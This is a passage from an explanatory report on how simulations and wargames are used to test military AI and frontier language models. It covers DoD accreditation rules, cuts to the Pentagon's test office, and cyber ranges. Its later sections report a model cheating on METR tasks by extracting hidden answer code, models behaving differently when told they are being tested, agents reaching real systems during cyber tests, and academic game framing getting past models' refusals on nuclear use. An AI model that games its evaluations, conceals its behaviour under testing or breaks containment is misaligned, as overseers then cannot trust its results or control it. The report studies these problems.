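(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

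Here *p* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of games, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With *p* = 20/21 and *n* = 21, this becomes

(1.044 ± 0.129) / 1.183

or about 77% to 99%. The games therefore show that the event is common under Payne's rules. They do not rule out that it would be absent from more than one game in five.

Even this range assumes that Payne's 21 games are independent, which is doubtful. The same three models played each other repeatedly under the same rules, so one model's habit could affect 14 of the 42 player records. If the games were so similar that they provided only as much information as ten independent ones, the interval would widen to between 66% and just over 99%. Goecks and Waytowich's test of their battle planner had a similar problem, since its 50 simulations came from only five plans.

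### Why a thousand runs do not remove bias

More runs reduce the effect of chance but not the effect of a slanted set-up. Suppose a model would order a strike in 35% of runs across all the ways an official might plausibly describe a crisis. A researcher who wants to measure that rate uses a single description, which happens to be alarming and raises the rate to 60%. More runs with that description would only bring the researcher's estimate closer to 60%.

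After 20 runs, the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way. After 1,000 runs, it is about 3 points, so the researcher can report 60% with great confidence and still be wrong by 25 points. Statisticians combine the two kinds of error by adding their squares:

typical error² = bias² + (standard error)²

Increasing the number of runs from 20 to 1,000 takes fifty times as much computing. It reduces the standard error from about 11 points to 1.5, but the typical error only falls from about 27 points to 25.

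It would be better to split the 1,000 runs evenly among 20 different descriptions, with 50 runs for each. The results would show how much the wording matters, and their average would usually be closer to the true answer. The average could still be wrong if one alarmed researcher wrote all 20 descriptions.

### Whether written reasons explain a choice

Researchers who want to know why a model escalated often look at what it wrote. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026) distinguishes between faithful explanations, which reflect how a model reached its decision, and plausible ones, which merely sound reasonable. Testing faithfulness requires an experiment, because a reader can judge only plausibility from the text.

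*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a simple test of whether a model's explanation of its decision is faithful. The researcher changes one thing in the prompt, then checks whether the decision changed and whether the new explanation mentions the change. The explanation is unfaithful if it leaves out a change that altered the decision, or if it cites something that made no difference.

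In a common version of this test, researchers slip a hint about the answer into a question. *Lie to Me* (2026) compares what models write while thinking with what they write in their final answers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale acknowledged the hints in 97.8% of its thinking but in only 5.3% of its answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. These figures are rough because they come from keyword searches, but the gap is very large. A researcher who reads only a model's final answer may miss what influenced it most.

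The study's faithfulness results also depended on which automatic grader scored the models. One rated them faithful 69.7% of the time, and another 82.6%. The graders disagreed most about hints that could lead a model to flatter the user.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's stated reasoning can be faithful even if it omits a hint the model was given. For example, a hint that a professor favours one answer might lead a model to recall a relevant fact. If the model cites only that fact, its explanation omits the hint but may describe the rest of its reasoning accurately. This is a fair objection to treating every omission as deception. The experiments used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, so it is less clear how far the results apply to the models in recent crisis games.

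Written reasoning can also affect what a model does. Elbaum and Panter's model escalated far less when it first had to write notes on how it would de-escalate. The instruction itself may have caused part of the drop, but the result suggests that writing the notes also had an effect. However, notes can influence a choice and still omit other things that influenced it.

### Claims about machine psychology

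Payne's paper relies heavily on the models' written reasoning. He describes Claude as a calculating hawk and Gemini as a madman, and says that reading strategic thought in their assessments is "not anthropomorphism, but direct observation". He also says the models produced these assessments unprompted, but his prompts required each model to assess its opponent's credibility and its own forecasting skill. The models chose only what to say on these subjects.

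The models' written forecasts are easy to check. Payne compared each one with the opponent's next move and found average errors of 85 points for Claude, 97 for GPT-5.2 and 149 for Gemini, on a ladder that runs from −95 to 1,000. These errors are evidence of how well the models predicted each other, but the evidence would be stronger with a comparison to a very simple forecast, such as that the opponent will repeat its last move.

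A model's statements about its own mind are harder to check. In one game, Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalation, then threatened its opponent's cities on the same turn. Payne concludes that Claude's self-awareness gave it licence to take risks. But *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* reports that changes in wording altered how models described their own states even when their functional state stayed the same. Claude may just have written a caveat common in strategic analysis. A model that recognises a test may also write for its examiners.

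Payne's design records enough to start testing the models' stated reasons. A researcher could replay the last turn of the mineral game many times, with the same history but without the deadline that GPT-5.2 cited as a reason for its nuclear strike. If GPT-5.2 still struck just as often, the deadline was probably not the reason.

The researcher could also ask the model what would have changed its decision. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) uses this approach, on the principle that a faithful answer should name a change that reverses the decision. If the answer is that the model would have held back with a stronger army, the researcher can strengthen the army and run the turn again.

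Until someone runs such tests, "calculating hawk" is a reasonable summary of how Claude played and wrote in these games, but the games are weak evidence of a lasting character that would appear under other rules.

### Controls for a sound study

A sound study would vary the prompt, the objective and the referee independently. Five prompt wordings, two objectives and three referees give 30 combinations, or 600 games if each is played 20 times. If a model escalates in nearly all 30 combinations, the habit probably belongs to the model, but escalation with only one referee suggests that the referee is influencing the result. Running each AI referee twice on the same moves would show how much of the variation is noise.

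Researchers should also publicly register their predictions and main measure before the first game, because a researcher who chooses the measure afterwards can often find a difference that arose by chance. Lamparth and colleagues compared players on 21 actions. If two groups were identical and each comparison had a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one of 21 independent comparisons would look significant about two times in three.

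Epstein wrote down four predictions before he saw his results. One was that disagreement within the panel would identify the rulings most likely to change. It failed, with a correlation of 0.02. He deserves credit for reporting this, but he kept the predictions in internal notes, so nobody else can verify them.

He proposes that every study with an AI judge publish a short statement of how the judging worked. It would give the method, the exact model and the software around it, how often the judge's rulings contradict each other, and how many rulings each conclusion rests on. Most researchers already have the records for this and would only need to add one repeat run.

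The logs are even more useful, because a sceptic with a complete record of the moves can rescore the same games on a different escalation scale and check whether the models still rank in the same order. Epstein offers his logs on request, and Payne has put his code and full results online.

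## How militaries use simulation when they test and approve AI

Before an armed force relies on an AI system, an official has to approve it, usually based partly on evidence from simulation. Because this evidence can mislead officials as easily as it can mislead researchers, the US Department of Defense has separate rules for testing the AI system and for deciding whether to trust the simulator.

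### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Both kinds must go through realistic testing that gives "sufficient confidence" they will work as expected against enemies who adapt and take countermeasures. They must also complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended or, if they can't, break off or ask the operator for input.

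Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. At the second review, the officials check that the tests covered realistic conditions, including enemy action, and that engineers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend ships or bases against incoming missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the reviews when there is an urgent military need. The waiver does not cover the directive's separate section on testing, which applies however the department buys the weapon.

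The directive recommends that testers use simulation "whenever feasible" after a weapon's first operational test to confirm that software updates have not damaged critical safety features. If an update gives the weapon a new operating state, that state needs further testing.

The directive sets no numerical standard for "sufficient confidence". Scharre (2023), an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, points out that the earlier version used the word "ensure" and calls the new wording softer. The new wording is also more realistic, since no finite number of tests can ensure that a weapon will never fail, but it leaves more to the reviewers' judgement. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the whole directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks of these weapons.

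The directive covers only weapons, so a planning tool such as Thunderforge would not normally need the senior reviews, even though its plans may influence what weapons hit.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

The Department of Defense's *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (2024) divides the approval of a simulator into the three steps named in its title.

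Verification establishes whether the software matches its designers' specification. If the specification limits the missile to turns of 40 g (40 times the force of gravity), testers can command a sharper turn and check that the simulated missile stays within the limit. The software can pass this test even if the real missile turns differently.

Validation establishes how accurately the simulation represents the real world for a particular use. Testers might fire real missiles at target drones, recreate the same shots in the simulator and compare the results. The Department of Defense's *Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation for Operational Test and Evaluation* (2024) forbids validating a simulation with the data used to create, fit or train it. Van Hamersveld and colleagues, who tuned their interceptor's simulator with data from three flights, would need data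 from other flights to validate it under this rule.

Simulated enemies need validation too, because an agent trained by self-play may be very hard to beat without accurately modelling any enemy pilot. The Defense Intelligence Agency makes the final decision on how simulations represent foreign forces.

Accreditation is the official decision that a simulation is acceptable for a specific purpose. For operational tests, which examine whether a system works under realistic conditions, an operational test agency accredits the simulation, not the company that built the simulator. The agency sets its criteria at the start, including how much uncertainty it will accept. Under guidance from the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, the agency must make its own assessment for its own use.

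The number of live trials limits what validation can find. Suppose the simulated missile hits its target 70% of the time and the real one only 50%. If testers fire ten real missiles and five hit, they cannot be confident that the simulator is wrong, because a missile with a true hit rate of 70% would hit five times or fewer in about 15% of such tests. Twenty hits in 40 firings would be much stronger evidence, since a missile with a 70% hit rate would do that badly less than 1% of the time.

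Forty missiles are expensive and some conditions cannot be staged, so the manual allows testers to validate parts of a model separately, or to use well-established physical laws to extend live results to new conditions. Testers must explain the limits of doing so, and a lack of live data may prevent accreditation.

### Why approval for training does not cover a weapon

Suppose the 40 firings reveal the error, and an air force wants to use the simulator to teach pilots to dodge missiles. A simulated missile that hits too often does little harm here, because pilots will mostly learn to be more careful than necessary. The training command could reasonably accredit the simulator without correcting the error.

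A company then uses the same simulator to test an autonomous fighter that fires two missiles at each target. The air force requires it to destroy at least 90% of its targets. If the two shots are independent, the simulated success rate is

1 − 0.3² = 0.91

and the fighter passes. With the real missile, the rate is

1 − 0.5² = 0.75

and it fails by a wide margin. The error that made training slightly too cautious makes the weapon look much better than it is. A million more simulated fights would only confirm the 91%.

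The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to estimate systematic error as well as chance variation, and to review any previously validated simulation before using it for a new purpose.

### Operational tests of AI-enabled systems

The Department of Defense's companion manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems, *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), covers AI-enabled software as well as weapons. It requires independent test data that the developers never see and that includes examples unlike the training data. For a dogfighting agent, the equivalent would be unfamiliar opponents and starting positions, which would guard against the failures that Freeman and colleagues described.

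Under the manual, simulation complements live data and helps testers examine rare or dangerous conditions. Testers can link real equipment to simulated forces and see what happens as parts of the system fail. They also have to consider the user, including whether an operator can recognise unexpected behaviour and respond in time. This matters at least as much for a decision aid as for a weapon, because a person is supposed to catch its bad advice.

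But the manual excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The first exclusion covers agents such as Falco, and the second covers language models that write battle plans. These systems are still subject to testing, because Directive 3000.09 covers any autonomous weapon and the Department of Defense has a general instruction on operational testing. However, the manual gives testers no detailed procedure for the two kinds of AI that appear most often in simulated combat.

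In 2025, the Department of Defense published further guidance on developmental testing, which looks for problems while a system is still being built. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) came out in February, followed in September by a guidebook on autonomous systems (Department of Defense, 2025). A third guidebook, *Modeling and Simulation for T&E Guidebook* (2025), covers simulation. The department's web page, *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, describes the methods and tools for assessing AI as "still emerging".

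America's allies also tie approval to a particular use. NATO's 2021 AI strategy calls for testing and assurance within well-defined use cases throughout a system's life, but its principles do not specify how much of that testing may be simulated. British defence safety rules call for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment, and simulation can supply some of that evidence.

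### The cuts to the Pentagon's testing office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in 1983, after failures that included malfunctioning M16 rifles in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. For weapons on its oversight list, the office approves the plan for using simulation and independently analyses the simulated results. It is therefore one of the main safeguards against a service or contractor relying on a simulator that overstates its weapon's performance.

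In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large cuts to the office. His memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), says an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cuts to save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

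Published figures for the cut differ because the sources count different things. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office had 94 staff and would keep 46, a cut of about half. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, counted authorised civilian posts, which fell by about three quarters, from 126 to 30.

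GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. An August 2026 letter from members of the congressional armed services committees, published by the Office of Senator Warren (2026), quotes further GAO findings that the number of programmes on the oversight list fell from 265 to 173 and that staff lost access for about two months to a central store of test data, which a contractor had managed. Testers need live data of this kind to check a simulation.

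The letter is not neutral, because its signatories want the department to reverse the cuts, but its figures come from GAO. The signatories also report that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by the end of July 2026. Without those reports, outsiders will find it harder to see how weapons performed in live tests. After Hegseth's memorandum, Congress used the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 to require the department to request enough money for the office to do its job.

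None of this shows that a defective AI weapon has gone undetected. GAO says several factors contributed to the shorter oversight list. Programmes that left the list must still undergo testing by their own service, but fewer independent experts now check that testing.

The department's January 2026 AI strategy gives simulation a larger role. One of its seven priority projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to speed up AI-enabled simulation and shorten the feedback loop between simulation, development and operations. The department also argues in the strategy that moving too slowly is a greater risk than imperfect alignment. Under the 2024 rules, a simulator from this project would still need accreditation for each use, and faster development would give the smaller testing office more to check.

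### AI Fight Club and its 114 years of tests

In May 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that it had held the first event of its AI Fight Club at a company centre in Virginia (Lockheed Martin, *AI Fight Club™*, 2026). Five teams of AI agents fought each other four against four in simulated air combat. The aim was to carry out the mission with few losses. Ansys Government Initiatives and ATG also took part.

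Lockheed Martin (2026) says its team ran 114 years' worth of tests in one month, which by the company's own figures would have used up 18 million aircraft and cost more than $540 trillion with real aircraft. That is about $30 million per aircraft, so the total is probably little more than the price of the aircraft lost. No air force would have run these tests with real aircraft, so the $540 trillion is not a saving in any useful sense.

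The 114 years of simulation are less impressive than they sound, because the number mostly measures computing power. Simulating 114 years in a month requires running about 1,370 times faster than real time. About 13 desktop computers could do this for duels at the speed of Sun and Tan's simulator, though fights between eight aircraft in a more detailed simulator need far more computing.

Simulation is very useful for finding flaws that the simulator can reproduce. In a million random fights, a flaw that appears in 1 of every 10,000 starting situations will turn up about 100 times. Developers can also run two versions of an agent through identical fights to see whether an update made it worse.

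Running a simulator for longer does not test an agent under conditions that the simulator leaves out. Suppose an agent gets through a million independent simulated fights without a certain dangerous failure. The true rate of that failure in the simulator is then probably below 3 in a million. But suppose there is also a 1% chance that the simulator omits something, such as a type of jamming, that would make the agent fail in one real fight out of ten. That possibility alone adds 1 in 1,000 to the expected failure rate in real fights, which is more than 300 times the limit from the simulated fights, and another million simulated fights would not reduce it.

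The company says it could evaluate how the agents performed "as they would have in the real world". Its two accounts of the event give no win rates and no comparison with live flights, so readers cannot check the claim. ASDNews' *LM's AI Fight Club Puts AI to the Test for National Security* (2025), which reprints the company's launch announcement, describes the environment as "aligned to DOD standards". Alignment with standards falls short of accreditation, which requires an authority to accept a particular version of the simulation for a stated use. The event may well have helped the teams improve their agents, which did not require accreditation.

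### An AI commander in Chinese wargames

The best-known Chinese work on AI command also takes place in simulation. In 2024 the South China Morning Post reported on a paper by researchers at the Joint Operations College of China's National Defence University, who had built an AI commander to take the top role in large computer wargames involving all branches of the armed forces. They modelled it on experienced human commanders and limited its memory so that it would forget, as people do.

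The AI commander was meant to stand in for senior officers in exercises, and it stayed in the laboratory. Chinese doctrine reserves command of real forces for the Communist Party. The work is good evidence that the Chinese military wants AI players for its wargames, but it does not show that China plans to put AI in charge of troops, or that the system commands well. By American definitions, the AI commander is part of a simulation and would need its own validation to show that it decides as a human commander would.

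### Whether simulation will replace live tests

Supporters of simulation have a strong case where live tests are impossible, because the alternative is not testing at all. The Department of Defense's manual gives examples such as enemy weapons that testers do not have and scenarios that are too large or too dangerous to stage. Live tests are artificial too. Safety rules kept the X-62A at least 1,000 feet from other aircraft, so testers needed a simulator to see what an agent would do at 100 feet.

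Critics worry that officials will also use simulation where live tests are possible but slow. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group POGO, stresses that operational testing examines whether a weapon is useful in combat, not only whether it meets its technical specification. The X-62A flights revealed differences that the simulators had missed, which supports the critics.

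The rules do not settle how far simulation can replace live data. The AI manual describes simulation as a complement to live data, but the simulation manual covers results used "in lieu of required live data", so the department already accepts some substitution, provided a test agency has accredited the simulation. How safe this is depends on how strict the agencies are and who checks their work, so the cuts to the testing office matter.

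According to the letter from the Office of Senator Warren, GAO also reported concerns that the services may be using rapid-development routes to avoid operational and live-fire testing. In February 2026, only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one such route were on the testing office's oversight list. This is evidence of limited oversight, but not evidence that simulation is replacing live tests, because developers in a hurry could cut back on both.

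A record of predictions would be better evidence for either side. Under the simulation manual, testers are already meant to repeat a cycle of predicting a live result, running the test and refining the model. The department could publish how often live results fell within the predicted range, without revealing how any weapon performed. If a simulator's 90% ranges contained the live result in 18 of 20 new tests, testers would have good reason to rely on it more under similar conditions. If they contained it in only 10 of 20, the simulator would need more live data before anyone used it to approve a weapon.

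## How combat simulation compares with safety tests of frontier AI models

AI companies and public institutes also use artificial settings to decide how far to trust an AI system. They test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and dangerous habits, such as deceiving users. Like military test agencies, they have to predict how a system will behave in use from how it behaves in tests, and they face several of the same problems.

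### Cyber ranges

The closest counterpart to a combat simulator is a cyber range, a simulated computer network that testers ask a model to attack. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, which represents a company's network. Taking it over completely requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a person about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average across all ten attempts and about 18 in the seven unsuccessful ones. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 successes in 10 attempts for a newer version of Mythos Preview and 3 in 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.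 The rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck, but the newer version also finished AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before.

Both ranges are easier to attack than many real networks. The attacker already has access, nobody defends the network, and a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can at least attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access.

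These omissions matter less to AISI than similar ones would to an air force. AISI wants to know whether a model is too weak to be dangerous, and an easy test errs on the side of caution because a model that can't take over an undefended network will rarely take over a defended one. An air force wants to know whether an agent is good enough to rely on, and an easy test makes the agent look better than it is. The AlphaDogfight simulator did this by giving each agent its opponent's exact position.

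Even in an easy test, a failure is reassuring only if the model failed at the skill being tested. AISI's Cooling Tower test focuses on attacks against the computers that run industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it, but it got stuck in the ordinary IT systems along the way, so AISI warned that the result did not necessarily show weakness against industrial systems. Any reassurance from the failure would have lasted only about a month.

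An undefended range also stops being informative once models routinely finish it. AISI plans new ranges with monitoring and active defences. These would be closer to wargames, and a model's score would depend partly on the quality of the defence.

### Whether models behave differently in a test

A language model may recognise that someone is testing it and act differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Evaluation awareness hardly arises with an agent like Falco, which received only numbers about two aircraft. Language models are trained on text that discusses safety tests. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, observed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about its test environment.

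Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, measured how much telling models that they are being tested changes their decisions about war. Twenty models played a national leader who was considering a full-scale war to force another government to change its policy. Each rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100. The prompt forecast the chance of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost, each as either low or high. Every model rated each of the 32 combinations ten times. Chupilkin then repeated the experiment with the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start of the prompt.

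Ratings fell for every model, from an average of 20.7 to 7.3. The sentence also changed which forecasts mattered most. Without it, the chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models; with it, civilian victims had the largest influence on 12. After Chupilkin adjusted for the narrower spread of scores, the main change was that success and domestic support counted for less, with no clear increase in the weight given to civilian victims. An examiner could not detect this change from the lower ratings alone.

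The experiment is good evidence that an announced safety test can understate a model's willingness to fight. It is weaker evidence about evaluation awareness, because the sentence told the models both that they were being tested and what the examiner valued. Telling them that the test was of strategic skill might have raised the ratings. Chupilkin acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of "tested", "alignment" and "human values". Neither version of the prompt closely resembles real use, since governments do not decide on war by asking for a number based on five one-word forecasts.

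A model may also regard a wargame as fiction, though nobody seems to have tested this directly. The nearest evidence comes from *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which uses a game where two invented states compete for a resource called oranium and only one has nuclear weapons. Several models refused to answer when the researchers asked directly about nuclear use, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game.

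The models may have answered because they thought nothing real was at stake, in which case they might be more cautious as advisers in an actual crisis. Or they may have accepted academic research as a legitimate reason for the question, in which case their choices in the game would better predict their advice in a crisis. The refusals alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right, but they do show that crisis games measure how models behave after the framing has removed one of their safeguards.

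A model could act with more restraint if it recognises a safety test, and more recklessly if it treats the crisis as a story. It is therefore hard to tell whether the rate of nuclear use in a wargame is higher or lower than it would be in a real crisis. Researchers could learn more by giving a model the same crisis as a game, as a safety test and as a request from a working headquarters. Suppose it recommended a nuclear strike in 40% of the games, 10% of the safety tests and 35% of the headquarters requests. The game would then be a better guide than the safety test to how the model would behave in a real headquarters, unless the model had recognised that the headquarters requests were also tests.

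### How the harness and the scoring change the result

A harness is the prompts, tools, memory and other software that connect a frontier model to a test task. Both the harness and the scoring can greatly change the result, and METR's June 2026 evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol is an extreme example.

METR tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon, the length of software task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR then had to decide how to count the cheating.

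| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, but METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks, so the upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work.

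How best to count cheating depends on the purpose of the test. A company that wants software written within the rules should count it as failure. Someone worried about misuse has more reason to count it as success, since an attacker will not care how the model got its result. However, the ability to exploit a flaw in one test may not carry over to anything else.

The same choice arises in combat simulation. Suppose an agent fights 100 duels, shoots down its opponent in 60, wins another 25 because the opponent drops below the altitude limit, and loses 15. Its win rate is 85% if the altitude wins count, 60% if they count as failures, and 80% if the researcher discards those duels. The AlphaDogfight rules counted altitude wins. A commander who wants to know how often the agent can shoot down an enemy needs the 60% figure.

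Testers also decide how much computing a model may use. For its shorter cyber tasks, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (small pieces of text that the model reads or writes). The fixed limit keeps results comparable over time but understates what recent models can do. On the ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens and expects that a higher limit would improve performance further. KataGo likewise became harder to beat when it examined more positions before each move. Results in both fields therefore mean little unless they are reported with the amount of computing used.

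Smaller details of a test can also affect its results. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often models cheat. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* cites research in which models' answers to multiple-choice questions changed with the order of the options, because models favour certain positions in a list. A crisis game with a menu of 30 moves could have the same problem. Shuffling the menu between runs would reveal it with almost no extra work.

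### Containment

Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, describe how AI agents reached real computer systems in 2026 during cybersecurity tests by OpenAI, AISI and outside testers of Anthropic's models. Testers therefore cannot rely on instructions or a model's judgement to keep a test inside its boundaries. The surrounding network has to block access to outside systems, and someone has to check that it does before the test starts.

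Most combat simulators have had no such problem because their agents can do very little. The agent in Sun and Tan's simulator, for example, can only fly and fire missiles. A language model that helps a headquarters plan operations, however, may have access to files, networks and other software. A military that tests such a model in an exercise needs the same barriers as a cyber range, especially if the exercise shares equipment with real operations.

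Stronger barriers can make a test more artificial and easier for a model to recognise. Lu and Bengio suggest using a monitor that receives copies of an agent's actions through a one-way channel and changes nothing the agent sees. This would give testers a record without giving the agent another sign that it is being tested, but they would still need a separate control to stop the agent.

### What a test can establish

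A test can support a claim that a behaviour is possible, that it occurs at a certain rate under stated conditions, or that it will not occur in use. Combat simulation supports these claims to very different degrees.

Combat simulation is very good at showing that a behaviour is possible, because one clear example is enough. When GPT-5.2 ordered a nuclear strike on the last turn of a game, it showed that a model with a record of restraint can abandon that restraint. The tester still has to rule out a software fault, and the example is evidence only about what the simulation represents. Falco's duels showed that an agent can learn to attack head-on, but not whether the attack would work with real guns.

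A claim about frequency holds only for the conditions of the test. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of AI systems that predict the consequences of actions, recommends specifying the domain, threat, time horizon and version tested in any safety claim. A claim about GPT-5.2's use of nuclear weapons in Payne's tournament, for example, should include his rules and deadlines. The first version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, which is compatible with a true success rate between about 11% and 60%, and that range applies only to a network that nobody defends.

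Even accurate rates for each condition can give the wrong overall rate. Suppose a planning model recommends an unlawful strike in 2% of situations with consistent reports and in 30% of situations with contradictory ones. If 5% of the simulated situations have contradictory reports, the overall rate in the simulation is

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 30% = 3.4%

If half of real situations have them, the rate in use is

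0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 30% = 16%

To correct this, the military would have to find out how often real reports contradict each other.

Combat simulation can rarely show that a behaviour will not occur in use. An enemy will look for conditions the testers left out, and each software update produces a system they have not tested. *Towards Safe World Models* warns against generalising from simulation results to safety in unrestricted operation. A clean test record can also be ambiguous. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly enough for OpenAI to notice. If future models show far less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because the models may have learned to hide it.

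### Simulation as part of a safety case

A claim that something will not happen needs a safety case, a structured argument of the kind British defence rules already require. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. The evidence can come from sources such as experiments, experts, formal proof, data from real use and models of the system. A wargame can therefore supply evidence for a safety case, but it is not a safety case itself because it contains no argument that the game's conditions cover the conditions of use.

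Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro relied heavily on that argument. The company claimed that a model could not do severe harm by secretly pursuing its own aims unless it understood its situation and was as stealthy as the most skilled people. It used test results to argue that Gemini lacked the necessary abilities. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), six outside reviewers found that DeepMind had not established that a model would need to be that stealthy to do such harm.

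Their best counter-example is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. The outage shows that a single change can do enormous damage before anyone stops it, but because it was an accident, it does not show that a deliberate saboteur would escape notice. Their other main example, a trading error that cost Knight Capital more than $460 million, falls short of their own threshold for severe harm, which is $1 billion in losses.

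Even a well-run test showing that a model has too little stealth cannot rule out severe harm if that harm does not require stealth. The reviewers also found that the case did not define "severe harm" or make clear where in Google the model would be used. An air force could make a similar mistake by treating an agent's wins in dogfights as evidence that the agent is safe to fly near crewed aircraft.

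However, simulation can be an essential part of a good safety case. Suppose an air force wants to claim that an autonomous fighter will not come within 1,000 feet of a friendly aircraft with people on board. Engineers install a limiter that overrides the agent, and a few careful flights confirm that it works in normal conditions. It would be too dangerous to fly hundreds of near-collisions with failing sensors to check that the limiter still works, but a simulator can run a million of them. Without those runs, the safety case would lack evidence for those conditions.

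The evidence from simulated near-collisions still depends on the rest of the safety case. Suppose the agent heads for a friendly aircraft by mistake once in 1,000 flights, and the limiter fails once in 1,000. If the two failures are independent, they coincide once in a million flights. But if both systems rely on the same position sensor, and a fault misleads both once in 10,000 flights, the risk is about a hundred times higher. *Towards Safe World Models* warns of this kind of shared weakness. A simulator will reveal it only if somebody has included the fault in the simulation. The air force also needs live flights to show that the simulator predicts the aircraft's movements well enough.

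There is no live evidence of this kind for language models in political crises. Yet military organisations have already begun using such models in open-ended wargames, where players describe their moves in ordinary language, to learn about the consequences of real decisions. Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Shall We Play a Game?*, reviewed 100 unclassified studies of AI in wargames and called for more research into safety and into how the models reach their decisions. They classify games partly by how much creative freedom the players and the referee have. More freedom can expose failures that a fixed menu of moves would hide, but it also makes the game harder to repeat and its failure rates harder to interpret.

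Without live evidence, a safety case for a model that advises on nuclear use would have to rely mainly on other evidence, such as proof that the model cannot send orders and experiments on how often officers reject its bad advice. Wargames would help find bad advice to use in those experiments. Even if the model passed every game, the results would be little evidence of how it would behave in a crisis unlike any of them.

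### What the two fields could adopt from each other

Safety testers could borrow the military practice of accrediting a simulation for one stated purpose, because a cyber range good enough to show that a model can attack a weak network may be useless for deciding whether a bank could stop the model's attack. Testers could also include an intelligent opponent more often, as wargamers have always done. Epstein's proposal to run AI judges twice and publish how often their judgements conflict applies to safety tests as much as to games, because many safety tests use an AI judge to grade answers.

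Militaries and their contractors could learn even more from how safety testers report results. AISI stated that its second set of results came from a newer version of the same model. METR published all three time horizons and explained that OpenAI had to approve its report and had a legal right to block conclusions that relied on confidential information. By contrast, the DASH-3 results omit the number of plans the judges scored, and Lockheed Martin's accounts of its AI Fight Club give no win rates. Militaries have to keep much of their data secret, but they rarely need to withhold the number of plans in a test.

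Chupilkin recommends that testers compare openly announced tests with less obvious ones. This would also be easy to do in crisis games. Outside reviews of safety cases would take more effort, though not much by military standards. The team that reviewed DeepMind's safety case worked about one day a week for three months and had limited contact with the company.
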